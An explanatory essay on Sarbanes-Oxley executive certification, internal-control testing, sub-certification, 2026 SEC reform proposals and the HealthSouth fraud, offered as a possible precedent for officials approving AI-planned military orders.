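# Sarbanes-Oxley executive certification as a precedent for approving AI-executed military orders

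## What a chief executive signs under Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a United States law on corporate accounting and auditing, enacted in July 2002. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each company that files regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, to sign a certification for every quarterly and annual report. A certification is a signed statement in which a named officer declares that a report or system meets a stated standard.

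At a large retailer, the chief executive signs a long document based on millions of entries for sales, returns, stock counts, rents and wages, posted over the quarter by shop staff, warehouse clerks, suppliers and software. Accountants and more software add up the entries and estimate what they don't record, such as how many customers will never pay. An official in a defence department may soon be asked to approve something similar, such as an order to disable an air-defence network, with targets, routes and timing that an AI system has worked out from more data than any staff could read. This is an AI-executed order, meaning a military order whose detailed planning, target selection or execution AI systems carry out. The approving official is the civilian or officer whose approval allows it to take effect. Whether that official could honestly sign anything like the executive's certificate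 depends on what each clause commits the signer to, and the answer differs between clauses.

### The executives who had not known

Enron, a Houston energy company, filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001, while claiming more than $60 billion in assets. It was the largest U.S. corporate bankruptcy up to then, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. A law journal article, *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-oxley Act of 2002*, describes how the company had shifted losses off its own books into a network of subsidiaries. Congress wanted to know which of Enron's leaders had understood this.

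Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, testified that he had not known certain details. William Powers, who led the company's internal investigation, disputed this, Fox News reported in February 2002. Kenneth Lay, the chairman, had told the investigators that the partnerships seemed all right because Andersen, the outside auditor, had signed off on them. Powers pointed out that Lay had also signed an approval sheet for one of the deals. Sherron Watkins, the Enron executive who had raised the alarm inside the company, believed that Skilling and the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, had deceived Lay, according to PBS (2002).

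Ignorance of this kind is hard to disprove, and sometimes it is real. An executive could approve a deal, rely on the auditor and say afterwards that nobody had explained it. The case of WorldCom, a telecommunications company, followed. The same law journal article calls its misstated losses apparently "simple fraud". A jury later convicted WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, according to The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*.

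The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 already required corporations to keep accurate records and run accounting controls. According to Lacey, George and Stoltenberg's *Assessing the Deterrent Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Certification Provisions*, the change Sarbanes-Oxley made in 2002 was to hold chief executives personally accountable.

What chief executives would be accountable for was less settled. President George W. Bush's ten-point plan of March 2002, preserved by The American Presidency Project, called for them to "personally vouch for the veracity, timeliness, and fairness" of their companies' disclosures. The SEC's first draft of a rule that June, *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*, asked for less, requiring officers to certify that the information was true "to their knowledge". In *Personal Responsibility for the Corporate Elite*,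 a commentary on the president's idea, Mokhiber wrote that nobody expected chief executives to track down each figure, and that the real value of personal responsibility was to give them a reason to build systems that got the figures right.

### Three things a signature can vouch for

A signer can make three different promises. The first is about a fact, that the accounts are right. The second is about the signer's own knowledge, that he or she knows of nothing wrong with the accounts. The third is about the process, that the company has a sound way of preparing accounts and the signer has examined it.

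Suppose a warehouse manager at the retailer has invented $40 million of stock, enough to matter to investors, and nobody at head office has noticed. An officer who certified that the stock figure was correct has made a false statement, even if honestly. An officer who certified only that they knew of no error has told the truth. An officer who vouched for the process of counting stock may or may not have told the truth. The company may have counted carefully and been deceived by a determined fraudster, or nobody may have checked the counts in years. Each promise also takes different evidence to disprove. A recount is enough to disprove the promise about the fact. Disproving the promise about knowledge requires evidence that the officer knew, such as an email from a subordinate warning them. To disprove the promise about the process, an investigator has to examine how the company counts stock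 and what the officer did to find out.

### Section 302, clause by clause

Section 302 of the Act, codified in title 15 of the U.S. Code, required the SEC to write a rule within 30 days under which the two officers certify six things. The final rule, the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), prescribed the text of the certificate and forbade any change to it, even one that seems inconsequential. The current rule, as shown in eCFR's *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports* in August 2026, also bars officers from having someone else sign for them under a power of attorney.

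The officer first states that he or she has reviewed the report. This is the only part of the certificate that a signer can verify completely. Posner's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* describes an SEC complaint alleging that a chief executive named Kushner signed both a filing and its certificate without having read either. The SEC expected about 20,000 companies to spend an average of five hours per report on the new duty, at a cost of roughly $1,125, according to *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2002), a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The SEC described those hours as time spent reading the report and thinking critically about it, so the officer does not have to redo the accounts.

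In clause 2, the officer certifies that, "based on the officer's knowledge", the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing material that would make its statements misleading. (A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important.) In clause 3, the officer certifies, with the same qualifier, that the financial statements and other financial information "fairly present in all material respects" the company's condition and results. The SEC reads fair presentation as a broader standard than compliance with generally accepted accounting principles, the usual US accounting rules. It includes choosing suitable accounting policies and making any extra disclosure that investors need for a materially complete picture. An officer therefore cannot truthfully sign if they know the accounts are misleading, even if the accounts follow every rule.

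If Congress had required chief executives only to certify that a report was accurate to their knowledge, it would have rewarded the Enron defence of ignorance, because the less an executive knew, the safer it would be to sign.

Clause 4 deals with this problem by having the officers state that they are responsible for establishing and maintaining internal controls, have designed those controls so that others in the company bring material information to them, have evaluated how well the controls work as of a date within 90 days before the report, and have presented their conclusions in the report. An officer who signs this and later claims not to have known about the invented stock would have to explain that ignorance, because the same officer certified a system for reporting such information upward.

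An internal control is a procedure meant to prevent an error or fraud, or to catch it before it reaches the published accounts. For example, a company may require one employee to order goods and a different one to approve payment. The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2003) traces the idea to auditing. As auditors moved from testing transactions in detail to testing samples, they had to judge whether the company's own procedures were reliable. The release defines internal control over financial reporting as a process that the chief executive and chief financial officer design or supervise, and that the board, management and staff carry out, to give "reasonable assurance" that the reporting is reliable. It covers accurate records, proper authorisation of receipts and spending, and the prevention or timely detection of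 unauthorised use of the company's assets.

Reasonable assurance means a high level of confidence, short of certainty. The statute's wording is more demanding, since it refers to controls designed "to ensure" that information reaches the officers. But no accounting process guarantees its result, and the SEC's definition reflects this. The SEC also separated internal control over financial reporting from a wider category, "disclosure controls and procedures", which covers everything a company must disclose, including matters not recorded in the ledger, such as new risks to the business. Clause 4 of the certificate now covers both.

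In clause 5 the officers certify that they have disclosed all significant deficiencies in the controls to the outside auditor and to the audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts). They also certify that they have identified for the auditor any material weakness, meaning a control failure that leaves a reasonable possibility that a significant misstatement will go uncaught. Finally, they certify that they have disclosed to both the auditor and the committee any fraud, "whether or not material", by management or by employees with a significant role in the controls. This includes a controller padding a travel claim by $300, presumably because of what it suggests about the person running the controls. Congress did not limit this clause to what the officers know, but the SEC's prescribed form softens it by tying the disclosure to their most recent evaluation.

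In clause 6, the officers indicate whether the controls changed significantly between their evaluation and the report, and whether the company has corrected any weaknesses.

Section 302 contains no penalty of its own, but an officer who signs a false certificate can face action under older securities laws. The SEC can bring a case over the defective filing, and both the SEC and private investors can sue for fraud.

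### Section 906 and its missing qualifier

The Act also requires a much shorter certificate, backed by criminal law. Under Section 906 (18 U.S.C. § 1350), the chief executive and chief financial officer must provide a written statement with each periodic report that contains financial statements. It certifies that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and that its information fairly presents, in all material respects, the company's condition and results. The certificate does not mention the officer's knowledge, so an officer who signs it is, read literally, guaranteeing the accounts.

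Section 906 penalises only officers who certify a report "knowing" that it does not meet the section's requirements. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine, 10 years in prison, or both. For a wilful certification, which must also be knowing, the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years. The officer in the warehouse example therefore signed a false statement but committed no crime under Section 906. An officer who refuses to sign also commits no offence under the penalty provision, although the company then has an incomplete report and a filing violation.

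A committee of the American Bar Association (2003) told the SEC that practitioners had become reasonably comfortable with the certificate's lack of a knowledge qualifier, because a knowledge requirement is always implicit in a criminal prosecution. But many companies had been sending the certificate to the SEC as private correspondence, and practitioners worried that if investors could read it and sue on it, a court might treat the officer's statement as a warranty. The committee wanted companies to be free to keep the certificate private or, failing that, to add a knowledge qualifier. After discussions with the Justice Department, the SEC made the certificate a public exhibit. Companies "furnish" it rather than "file" it, a weaker legal status that the committee had supported.

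The drafting history suggests haste more than a deliberate plan to make executives into guarantors. According to the American Bar Association letter, the Senate's banking committee wrote a simple two-part civil certificate, and Senators Joe Biden and Orrin Hatch added a nearly identical criminal one on the Senate floor. The House passed its own criminal version on July 16, 2002, the day after the Senate passed its bill. The committee that merged the bills then expanded the civil certificate to six elements, apparently copying them from an April bill by Representative John LaFalce. It did not change the criminal certificate to match, and it published no report explaining why.

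Sorted by what the signer vouches for, the statements in the two certificates look like this:

| Statement | What the officer vouches for | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| 302, clause 1: has reviewed the report | A fact about the officer's own conduct | The officer did not read it |
| 302, clause 2: no material untruth or misleading omission | Own knowledge | The officer knew of one |
| 302, clause 3: fair presentation | Own knowledge | The officer knew that the picture misled |
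| 302, clause 4: responsibility for controls, their design and evaluation | Process | The officers never evaluated the controls, or reported a conclusion they had not reached |
| 302, clause 5: weaknesses and fraud disclosed to auditor and audit committee | Process, and the fact of disclosure | The officers held back something their evaluation had turned up |
| 302, clause 6: later changes in controls | Process | The report leaves out a significant change |
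| 906: full compliance and fair presentation | Fact | The report is wrong, whoever caused the error (a crime only if the officer knew) |

The officer vouches for the accounts themselves only in the last row, and the criminal penalty there depends on what the officer knew. The certification therefore relies mostly on the statements about process.

### An outside opinion on the controls, and the return of pay

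Section 404 adds an outside check so that officers are not the only ones judging their own controls. As codified in the U.S. Code, it requires each annual report to contain management's assessment of the company's controls over financial reporting, and the accounting firm that audits the company to report on that assessment. The firm's independent opinion on whether the controls work is called the auditor attestation.

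Many companies do not need an auditor's attestation. Congress exempted smaller companies in 2010 and "emerging growth" companies, broadly those new to the stock market, in 2012. In May 2026 the SEC proposed a change that it estimated would newly exempt 26.7% of reporting companies, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who favours simpler categories but opposes the proposal as drafted, told the SEC that about 81% of the domestic companies it had analysed could then go without an attestation. Auditors would still check these companies' accounts and officers would still sign under Section 302, but no outsider would have given an opinion on the process the officers were vouching for.

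The SEC has also proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, a plan that Sagalow (2026) discusses in *Should advisors even care if SEC green-lights semiannual reporting?*. Officers of a company that switched would presumably sign half as often, and a weakness in the controls could go longer before anyone had to sign a statement about it.

Section 304 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to repay the company if misconduct leads it to break the reporting rules in a material way and it has to restate, or formally correct, its published accounts. They must return any bonus, incentive pay or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the faulty accounts first came out, plus their profits from selling the company's shares in that period. The U.S. Code does not require a false certificate for this clawback, nor does it specify whose misconduct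 counts.

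## How a company builds the basis for the signature

The retailer in the warehouse example, here called Ardley, is an invented company with 30 units, made up of 24 store regions, four warehouses, an online shop and a central finance office. Its financial year ends on January 31. On January 29 a truck delivers 6,000 coats to one of the warehouses. A clerk scans the pallets, and the software adds $300,000 to both the value of Ardley's inventory and the amount Ardley owes suppliers. In late March the chief executive will sign a certificate that covers this entry and millions of others, after looking at almost none of them.

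The entry could be wrong for several reasons. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) lists arithmetic mistakes, misapplied accounting rules and fraud as examples. The clerk could scan a pallet twice or enter a January date for coats that arrived in February, or the warehouse manager could record coats that never came. Ardley has a control mainly to prevent the last of these. Whenever a delivery is worth more than $100,000, a stock controller who does not work for the warehouse manager recounts the pallets and signs the delivery record.

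### Testing a control

Ardley's head of purchasing is the "process owner" for deliveries, the manager responsible for everything from the order to the payment, and has to show that the recount works. A tester first checks the recount's design by following one delivery from the order to the ledger and asking whether the recount would catch a false entry if staff always did it properly. If the stock controller reported to the warehouse manager, the recount would fail this test, because the manager could tell the controller what to write.

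The second test is of operation, or whether staff really did the recounts. Ardley took 2,000 of these large deliveries during the year. The tester picks 25 at random and looks for the signed record of each. (Software performs some controls by itself, such as blocking a payment when the invoice doesn't match the order, and those need a different kind of test.)

A clean sample of 25 is limited evidence that staff did every recount. If they had skipped the recount on 5% of deliveries, or 100 of the year's 2,000, a random sample of 25 would still include none of the skipped recounts about 28% of the time. A sample of 60 would miss them all less than 5% of the time. Ardley can gain confidence by testing more records, but even checking all 2,000 wouldn't prove that anyone counted the pallets, because staff can sign a delivery record without counting.

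### From deficiency to material weakness

Suppose three of the 25 deliveries had no recount. Ardley then has a deficiency, because the control, as staff ran it, could not reliably prevent an error or catch it in time. A significant deficiency is more serious, and important enough to deserve the attention of the people who oversee the company's accounts, mainly the audit committee. The most serious grade is a material weakness.

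The classification depends on how large an error could have slipped through and how likely that was. Suppose Ardley's accountants treat any error above $20 million as material. If an outside team counts the whole warehouse every January, the skipped recounts could leave only a small error in the annual accounts, and Ardley probably has a simple deficiency. If the team counts only some of the aisles, so that $12 million of invented stock could go unnoticed, the audit committee should hear about it. If the warehouse holds $600 million of stock and its manager controls both the records and the count, Ardley has a material weakness even if no stock is missing. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard that outside auditors follow when they examine controls, a material weakness may exist even when a company's accounts are not materially misstated.

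Under the same standard, a company with a single material weakness cannot count its controls as effective, even if 400 controls work. Its officers can still sign the Section 302 certificate truthfully, provided they report that the controls are ineffective.

Ardley's annual conclusion covers its controls as they stood at year-end, January 31. If it discovers the weakness in August, gives the count to someone else and tests the new arrangement before year-end, it can properly report that its controls were effective on that date.

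### Signatures from the units

In February each of the 30 unit heads signs a sub-certification, a subordinate's statement that a more senior signer relies on. Neither the Act nor the SEC's rules require sub-certifications, and the SEC has offered no substantive guidance on them, according to *One More Anniversary* (Lynn, 2022). Lynn is a securities lawyer who was at the SEC while companies were putting the Act into practice.

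Companies adopted sub-certification to get information and legal protection. The chief executive cannot know about the coats, but the head of the warehouse can, and may mention a problem when asked to sign. To convict an executive under Section 906, prosecutors must prove that the executive knew the report did not comply, and Lynn points out that this is harder if subordinates had stated in writing that it did.

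The wording of a sub-certification matters for both purposes. Lynn considers specific sub-certifications better evidence of what the executive believed. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide for companies, recommends limiting each one to what the signer personally knows and is responsible for, and suggests that specific facts can be more useful than general conclusions. If a warehouse head signs that an outside team counted the stock on January 30 and 31 and found $210,000 less than the ledger showed, head office can compare that figure with the count sheets, which it couldn't do with a statement that the warehouse head knows of no material errors.

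There is a reasonable case against sub-certification. Congress wanted final responsibility to rest with the chief executive and the finance chief, and FindLaw warns that sub-certifications may shift it to someone else or leave it unclear who holds it. Ardley's warehouse head did not choose the stock software or set the sales targets, and earns a small fraction of what the chief executive does, but the company will have this person's signature on file if the accounts turn out to be false.

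Sub-certification can also turn into form-filling. The same form arrives every quarter, and after two years without a problem a busy manager may sign it in a minute. Lynn advises companies to ask whether their signers have come to treat the process as a formality, and whether there is a plan for someone who refuses to sign. A refusal may be the most valuable result of the process, and a company that treats refusals mainly as a threat to the filing deadline will probably get few of them.

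Both objections apply more strongly to general statements than to specific ones. A unit head will find it harder to sign for a stock count without looking at it, and if the count is false, investigators can work out who was in a position to know. But this is lawyers' advice, and neither guide includes figures on how often unit heads sign without checking.

### Review inside the company

The sub-certifications go to Ardley's disclosure committee, which includes its chief lawyer, controller and head of investor relations. The SEC recommended committees like this in 2002 but did not require them. The members compare the draft report with the sub-certifications and the test results, and they can notice things that no single unit head would. For example, three warehouse heads might each mention a late supplier. Each delay is a nuisance on its own, but together they could leave Ardley short of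 spring stock, which investors would want to know.

Ardley's internal auditors are employees who examine the other departments and report to the audit committee. This year they visit ten of the 30 units and repeat some of the tests there, including a recount of pallets. They don't work for the unit heads, so they have less reason to accept a convenient answer. The New York Stock Exchange has proposed giving newly listed companies up to five years to set up an internal audit department, and the Institute of Internal Auditors has asked the SEC to reject the proposal (Cohn, 2026, *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*).

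Management then writes its annual Section 404 report on the controls. The company's officers sign their certificates for the other three quarters without a new Section 404 report.

### The outside auditor's opinion

The outside audit firm now prepares its attestation. Under AS 2201, it needs enough evidence for reasonable assurance about whether any material weakness existed at year-end. It starts with the accounts as a whole, the main risks to them, and company-wide controls such as the audit committee's oversight. It then identifies the particular accounts that could be materially wrong, considers what could go wrong in each, and tests the controls meant to prevent it. At Ardley, stock would be one of the main accounts to examine. The standard doesn't require tests of controls whose failure could not lead to a material misstatement, so the firm may never test the controls over petty cash.

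The auditor may use work that Ardley's staff have already done, and can rely on it more the more competent and objective the person who did it. The auditor should not use work from someone with little objectivity, however skilled they are. For riskier controls, the auditor has to do more of the testing personally. The warehouse manager's own assurance about the recount would therefore give the auditor very little evidence, although the chief executive may have relied on something similar in a sub-certification.

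AS 2201 also says that controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than honest error, and it tells auditors to consider the risk that senior managers will override the controls. A finance chief could falsify the accounts by ordering a late $30 million adjustment at head office, without deceiving anyone at the warehouses. All 30 sub-certifications could still be true. The auditor must therefore examine how the company closes its books, including who can make journal entries and who approves them.

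The auditor does not have to collect enough evidence to judge these controls each quarter. When Ardley's officers sign in the spring, summer and autumn, they rely mostly on the company's internal work, last year's attestation and the auditor's limited review of the quarterly figures.

In late March the two officers read the annual report before signing. FindLaw suggests they ask what supports each statement, who has verified it, how it might be wrong and whether anything is missing.

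### The arithmetic of 30 signatures

If each of the 30 unit heads is right 99% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.99^30, or about 74%. In roughly one year out of four, at least one of the statements the chief executive relied on when signing would be wrong. For a 99% chance that all 30 are right, Ardley would need unit heads who each made about one mistake in 3,000 signatures.

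A chief executive who relied only on the signatures would therefore have a poor basis for believing all of them. Most mistakes would involve small sums, though, so the accounts would be materially wrong less often than one year in four.

The other checks improve the odds considerably. Ardley's finance office compares each unit's figures with separate records such as bank statements, suppliers' accounts and stock counts. Suppose this reconciliation catches 70% of the wrong sub-certifications, internal audit then catches 80% of those remaining in the ten units it visits, and the outside audit catches half of the rest. All these rates are invented.

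| Checks so far | Share of remaining errors that the latest check catches | Chance that no wrong sub-certification survives |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures only | None | 74% |
| Plus reconciliation | 70% | 91% |
| Plus internal audit | 80% in ten units, none in the other 20 | 94% |
| Plus outside audit | 50% | 97% |

None of these checks is especially good, but together they reduce the chance of a surviving error from 26% to about 3%. Reconciliation contributes the most to this reduction, partly because it comes first and partly because it covers every unit.

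The calculation assumes that errors and failed checks are independent, which is often untrue. If all 30 units used the same faulty stock software, they would tend to be wrong at the same time. This would raise the chance of all 30 signatures being right. If the errors always came together, all 30 would be right 99% of the time. But in the remaining 1% every signature would be wrong, no unit's figures would look out of line with the others, and a reconciliation that used the same software's records would find nothing. A physical count might find the problem because it doesn't depend on the software, but more signatures would not help much.

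### Who checks the auditor

Ardley pays the firm that judges its controls. A firm that reports a material weakness embarrasses the managers it works with every year and may lose the client. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other work, which gave Andersen a second reason to keep Enron happy.

Sarbanes-Oxley reduced this conflict but didn't remove it. The audit committee, made up of independent directors, now hires the auditor, sets its fee and oversees its work, so finance chiefs can't dismiss a difficult firm on their own authority. The Act also bars audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. But Ardley still pays the fee, and the committee can choose another firm.

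The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. Every year it inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients, and it inspects most smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors review a selection of each firm's audits, so this check also depends on sampling, and they might never open the Ardley file. The SEC supervises the PCAOB.

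The PCAOB also regulates how audit firms check the quality of their own work. It adopted stricter standards in 2024 but proposed withdrawing some of them in June 2026. One was a requirement that the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality-control systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Bramwell (2026) reports in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* that the SEC approved amendments to the quality-control standard in early November and that the standard takes effect on December 15, 2026.

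### The SEC's plan for fewer attestations

The SEC's 2026 plans for auditor attestation and half-yearly reporting were both still proposals at the start of December.

Under the first proposal, only the top tier of companies would still need an attestation. *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* (Perry, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company would generally enter this tier once its public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, had been at least $2 billion for two years in a row and it had been filing reports for at least five years. The proposal would exempt about 60% of the companies that must now obtain an attestation.

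The SEC argues that lower costs would encourage more companies to go public and stay public. Exempt companies would still assess their own controls. The top tier would hold about 93.5% of the market's public float, so most of investors' money would still be in companies with an attestation. Yet the SEC acknowledges, as Perry and colleagues note, that attestations improve both the accounts and the reliability of management's own assessment. It says investors might favour companies that pay for one voluntarily.

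Georgiev objects that many of the companies that would be exempt are not small. GE Vernova, an energy company split off from General Electric, has about 75,000 employees and a public float of $144 billion. It already obtains an attestation but would no longer have to, because it has filed reports under its own name for less than five years. Georgiev calls the evidence "mixed at best" that lower compliance costs bring more companies to the stock market. He also rejects the market-wide percentage as a measure, because the existing rules work company by company. An attestation at one company does not protect someone whose savings are in an exempt one.

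Audit firms have money at stake too, which is a reason to treat their objections with some caution. They could lose more than $400 million in fees, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Umesh (2026) in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*. That is about $235,000 for each of the roughly 1,700 companies affected, which gives a rough idea of what a company would save.

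Since the SEC accepts that attestations work, the disagreement is mostly about whether they are worth their price.

### Half-yearly reports

The second proposal, described in the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), would let companies replace their quarterly reports with one half-yearly report on a new form. SEC chairman Paul Atkins argued that rigid rules had prevented companies and their investors from deciding how often to report, according to the press release *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (Newsfile).

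Almazora (2026) reported in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* that three bodies representing or certifying investment professionals had warned that the change would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients. Wharton professors Schrand, Zhu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

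Nearly all the public comments opposed the change. *Thousands wrote to the SEC about quarterly reporting* (Estrada, 2026) describes a database of the letters that Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, built using AI. By July 7 it classed 7,994 of 8,080 letters as opposed. Keep It Quarterly, a campaign group, later put the total above 200,000, with 99% opposed, in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026). As the title suggests, Atkins was not persuaded. Letters solicited by a campaign are a poor guide to general opinion. The 33 letters in Zach's July count from people in active corporate roles may be more informative, because the change would reduce their work. Of these, 25 opposed it and two supported it.

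ExxonMobil's finance chief, Neil Hansen, supported the change. He told the SEC that investors now pay more attention to earnings releases and presentations than to the quarterly filing, Estrada reported, and that Exxon would expect to keep publishing quarterly figures in its earnings releases even if it switched to semiannual reporting. This answers much of the worry about missing information. But companies submit those releases on a form that doesn't include the Section 302 certificate. If Ardley switched and followed Exxon's example, investors would still see its figures for the quarters ending in April and October, but no officer would have certified them. The SEC has asked for comments on how the change would affect how often officers certify disclosure controls, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*.

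## HealthSouth and Basin Water: when the certified accounts were false

HealthSouth, based in Birmingham, Alabama, ran surgery, imaging and rehabilitation clinics across the United States. On August 14, 2002, about two weeks after Section 906 took effect, its chief executive, Richard Scrushy, and its finance chief, Weston Smith, certified second-quarter accounts that overstated the company's assets by more than $1 billion. Smith went to prison, but a jury acquitted Scrushy, who said he hadn't known the accounts were false.

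Basin Water, a small California maker of water-treatment equipment, had to correct its accounts for 2006 and 2007. The SEC sued the two officers who had certified the original accounts. The case was the first chance for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to decide what the certificate requires of the person who signs it.

### How HealthSouth invented $2.7 billion

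Like other American health companies, HealthSouth billed insurers for more than it expected them to pay. It recorded the full bill as revenue and then subtracted an estimate of the unpaid part, called the contractual adjustment. If a clinic bills $1,000 and expects to receive $600, the adjustment should be $400. An accountant who enters $300 instead overstates the clinic's income by $100 without changing the bill. Because the books have to balance, the accountant must also invent $100 of assets.

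The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*, alleged that HealthSouth's staff added $70 million of fictitious income in 1996, $700 million in 1997 and a total of $2.74 billion by the end of 2002. The invented assets included about $370 million of cash.

Staff called the gap between real earnings and Wall Street's forecasts "the hole" and the false entries "dirt", according to the charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Weston L. Smith*. They knew the auditors questioned additions to property and equipment above a certain size, so they kept the false additions below that size. They raised inventory by a different amount at each clinic, because equal increases might have looked suspicious. They made few false entries, if any, for clinics in states that required separate audits, according to Scrushy's indictment. In one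 quarter they made more than 126,000 false entries, Smith said in CU Denver Business School's *Former HealthSouth CFO discusses fallout multi billion dollar fraud scandal* (2016).

The kind of sampling Ardley's testers do works best when nobody has arranged the records with the test in mind. At HealthSouth, the people who prepared the books knew where the auditors would look.

The indictment alleged that between 1997 and 2002 Scrushy signed 13 letters falsely assuring the auditors that HealthSouth had properly recorded its material transactions. The alleged false assurances therefore began before Sarbanes-Oxley, which added a required certificate and a prison term of up to 20 years for signing a false one.

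### What the August certificate did to Weston Smith

In the summer of 2002, some accountants told their supervisors that they would make no more false entries. The same summer, Smith told Bill Owens, another senior executive, that he was leaving because he couldn't go on filing false reports, according to Owens's later testimony reported in BioWorld. CU Denver Business School describes Smith as distraught when he realised that the new Act made him personally responsible for the figures.

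The indictment doesn't name the officer who balked at signing the August report, but the description fits Smith, who eventually signed it. Scrushy allegedly agreed to a plan to secure this officer's cooperation. Under the plan, HealthSouth would stop inventing income and blame the fall in profit on a government announcement about Medicare payments. It would leave more than $1 billion of false assets on the books and reduce them gradually. The reluctant officer would become finance chief of a division that HealthSouth planned to spin off, whose books were largely free of false entries. The others would also promise to "not play games anymore".

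The threat of prison did not stop Smith from certifying false accounts, but it may have stopped part of the fraud. In the charge about the next quarter's certificate, prosecutors alleged that HealthSouth had again overstated its assets, but not its net income for that quarter. The accountants' refusal to make false entries could have had the same effect, and the charges do not show whether the threat, the refusal or both were responsible.

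Smith was the first HealthSouth executive to report the fraud to the authorities, but he did so almost seven months after signing the certificate, when he no longer held the post that required him to sign. He testified that he contacted his lawyer about the fraud on February 27, 2003, and met federal officials on March 11, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exec Calls HealthSouth Hot Line a Joke*.

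The certificate looks like one cause of Smith's decision to go to prosecutors, and perhaps an important one. Smith told the jury that he had been scared to sign false statements, Connecticut Public (2005) reported, and HealthSouth executives cited the Act as a reason for wanting to stop. The certificate was also evidence of a crime, and it bore his name, which probably weighed on him over the winter. But it was not enough to send him to prosecutors in August. His fear first led him to try to leave, and then he signed anyway. Scrushy's lawyers suggested that Smith and Owens were trying to save themselves.

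If so, it worked poorly for Smith. A judge sentenced him to 27 months in prison, the harshest sentence in the case up to then, according to JURIST's *HealthSouth whistle-blower sentenced to 27 months in prison, $1.5 million fine* (2005). Prosecutors had asked for five years and said he would have deserved more if he hadn't come forward. A finance chief at another company who followed the case could fairly have concluded that it was better to refuse to sign than to sign and come forward later.

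### The case against Scrushy

Prosecutors first charged Scrushy with three certification offences. One was for the certificate he signed himself on August 14, and the other two were for certificates he wanted others to sign. In November 2002, when someone else was briefly chief executive, Scrushy allegedly caused that person and the finance chief to certify false third-quarter accounts. On March 18, 2003, he allegedly tried to get the finance chief, who was already cooperating with the government, to certify an amended version that was also false. Prosecutors evidently believed they could use Section 906 against someone who pressed another person to sign, as well as against the signer.

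In *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, Scrushy challenged the section as unconstitutional and asked the court to dismiss three counts in a revised indictment. A certification charge still reached the jury, as one of 36 counts.

The trial opened in January 2005. Fifteen HealthSouth employees had already pleaded guilty. Six of them, including five former finance chiefs, testified against Scrushy, according to Corporate Crime Reporter. Owens had also secretly recorded conversations with Scrushy for the FBI.

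Scrushy's lawyers argued that these witnesses had committed the fraud and hidden it from him. Jim Goodreau, HealthSouth's former head of security and Scrushy's former bodyguard, testified that Owens had apparently taken charge of HealthSouth by 2001, a year in which Scrushy spent roughly seven months living in Florida, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Scrushy Trial Continues, With Security Testimony* (2005). Harvey Kelly, an accountant who had investigated other corporate frauds, said that he had seen no emails, faxes or memos indicating that Scrushy knew, and that any chief executive must rely on other people, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Accountant Testifies Again in Scrushy Trial* (2005).

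The prosecution had no documents, so it depended heavily on witnesses who had admitted to years of lying. Smith conceded under cross-examination that Owens had tipped him off about the FBI recordings by pointing to himself and mouthing "I'm wired". The defence stressed that none of the recordings included Smith.

In June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted Scrushy on all 36 counts. CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* called the verdict a surprise setback for prosecutors, whose case had seemed among the strongest of its kind.

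### Why the certificate added so little

John Coffee, a securities law professor at Columbia University, attributed Scrushy's acquittal to the trial's location. Scrushy was a well-known benefactor in Birmingham, and Coffee thought jurors in a neutral city, some of them with business experience, would have convicted him quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy*. Coffee may be right, and one verdict is poor evidence of how hard the offence is to prove.

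The case had another weakness that didn't depend on where it was tried. For the certification charge, prosecutors had to prove much the same thing as for the fraud charges, namely that Scrushy knew of the fraud. A jury that believed he knew would naturally have found that he also filed a false certification, the securities litigator Timothy Hoeffner told The New York Sun. If jurors weren't convinced that he knew, the certification charge would fail along with the others. The charge added a possible penalty but didn't make Scrushy easier to convict.

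The certificate Scrushy signed in August was also only a Section 906 certificate. In effect, he guaranteed the accounts without having to describe any system for checking them. The SEC adopted the text of the longer Section 302 certificate, which includes statements about controls, two weeks after HealthSouth filed. If he had signed that version, prosecutors could have asked how a chief executive who had designed and evaluated the company's controls could have missed $370 million of nonexistent cash. He would have found that hard to answer, though prosecutors would still have needed to prove he knew the accounts were false.

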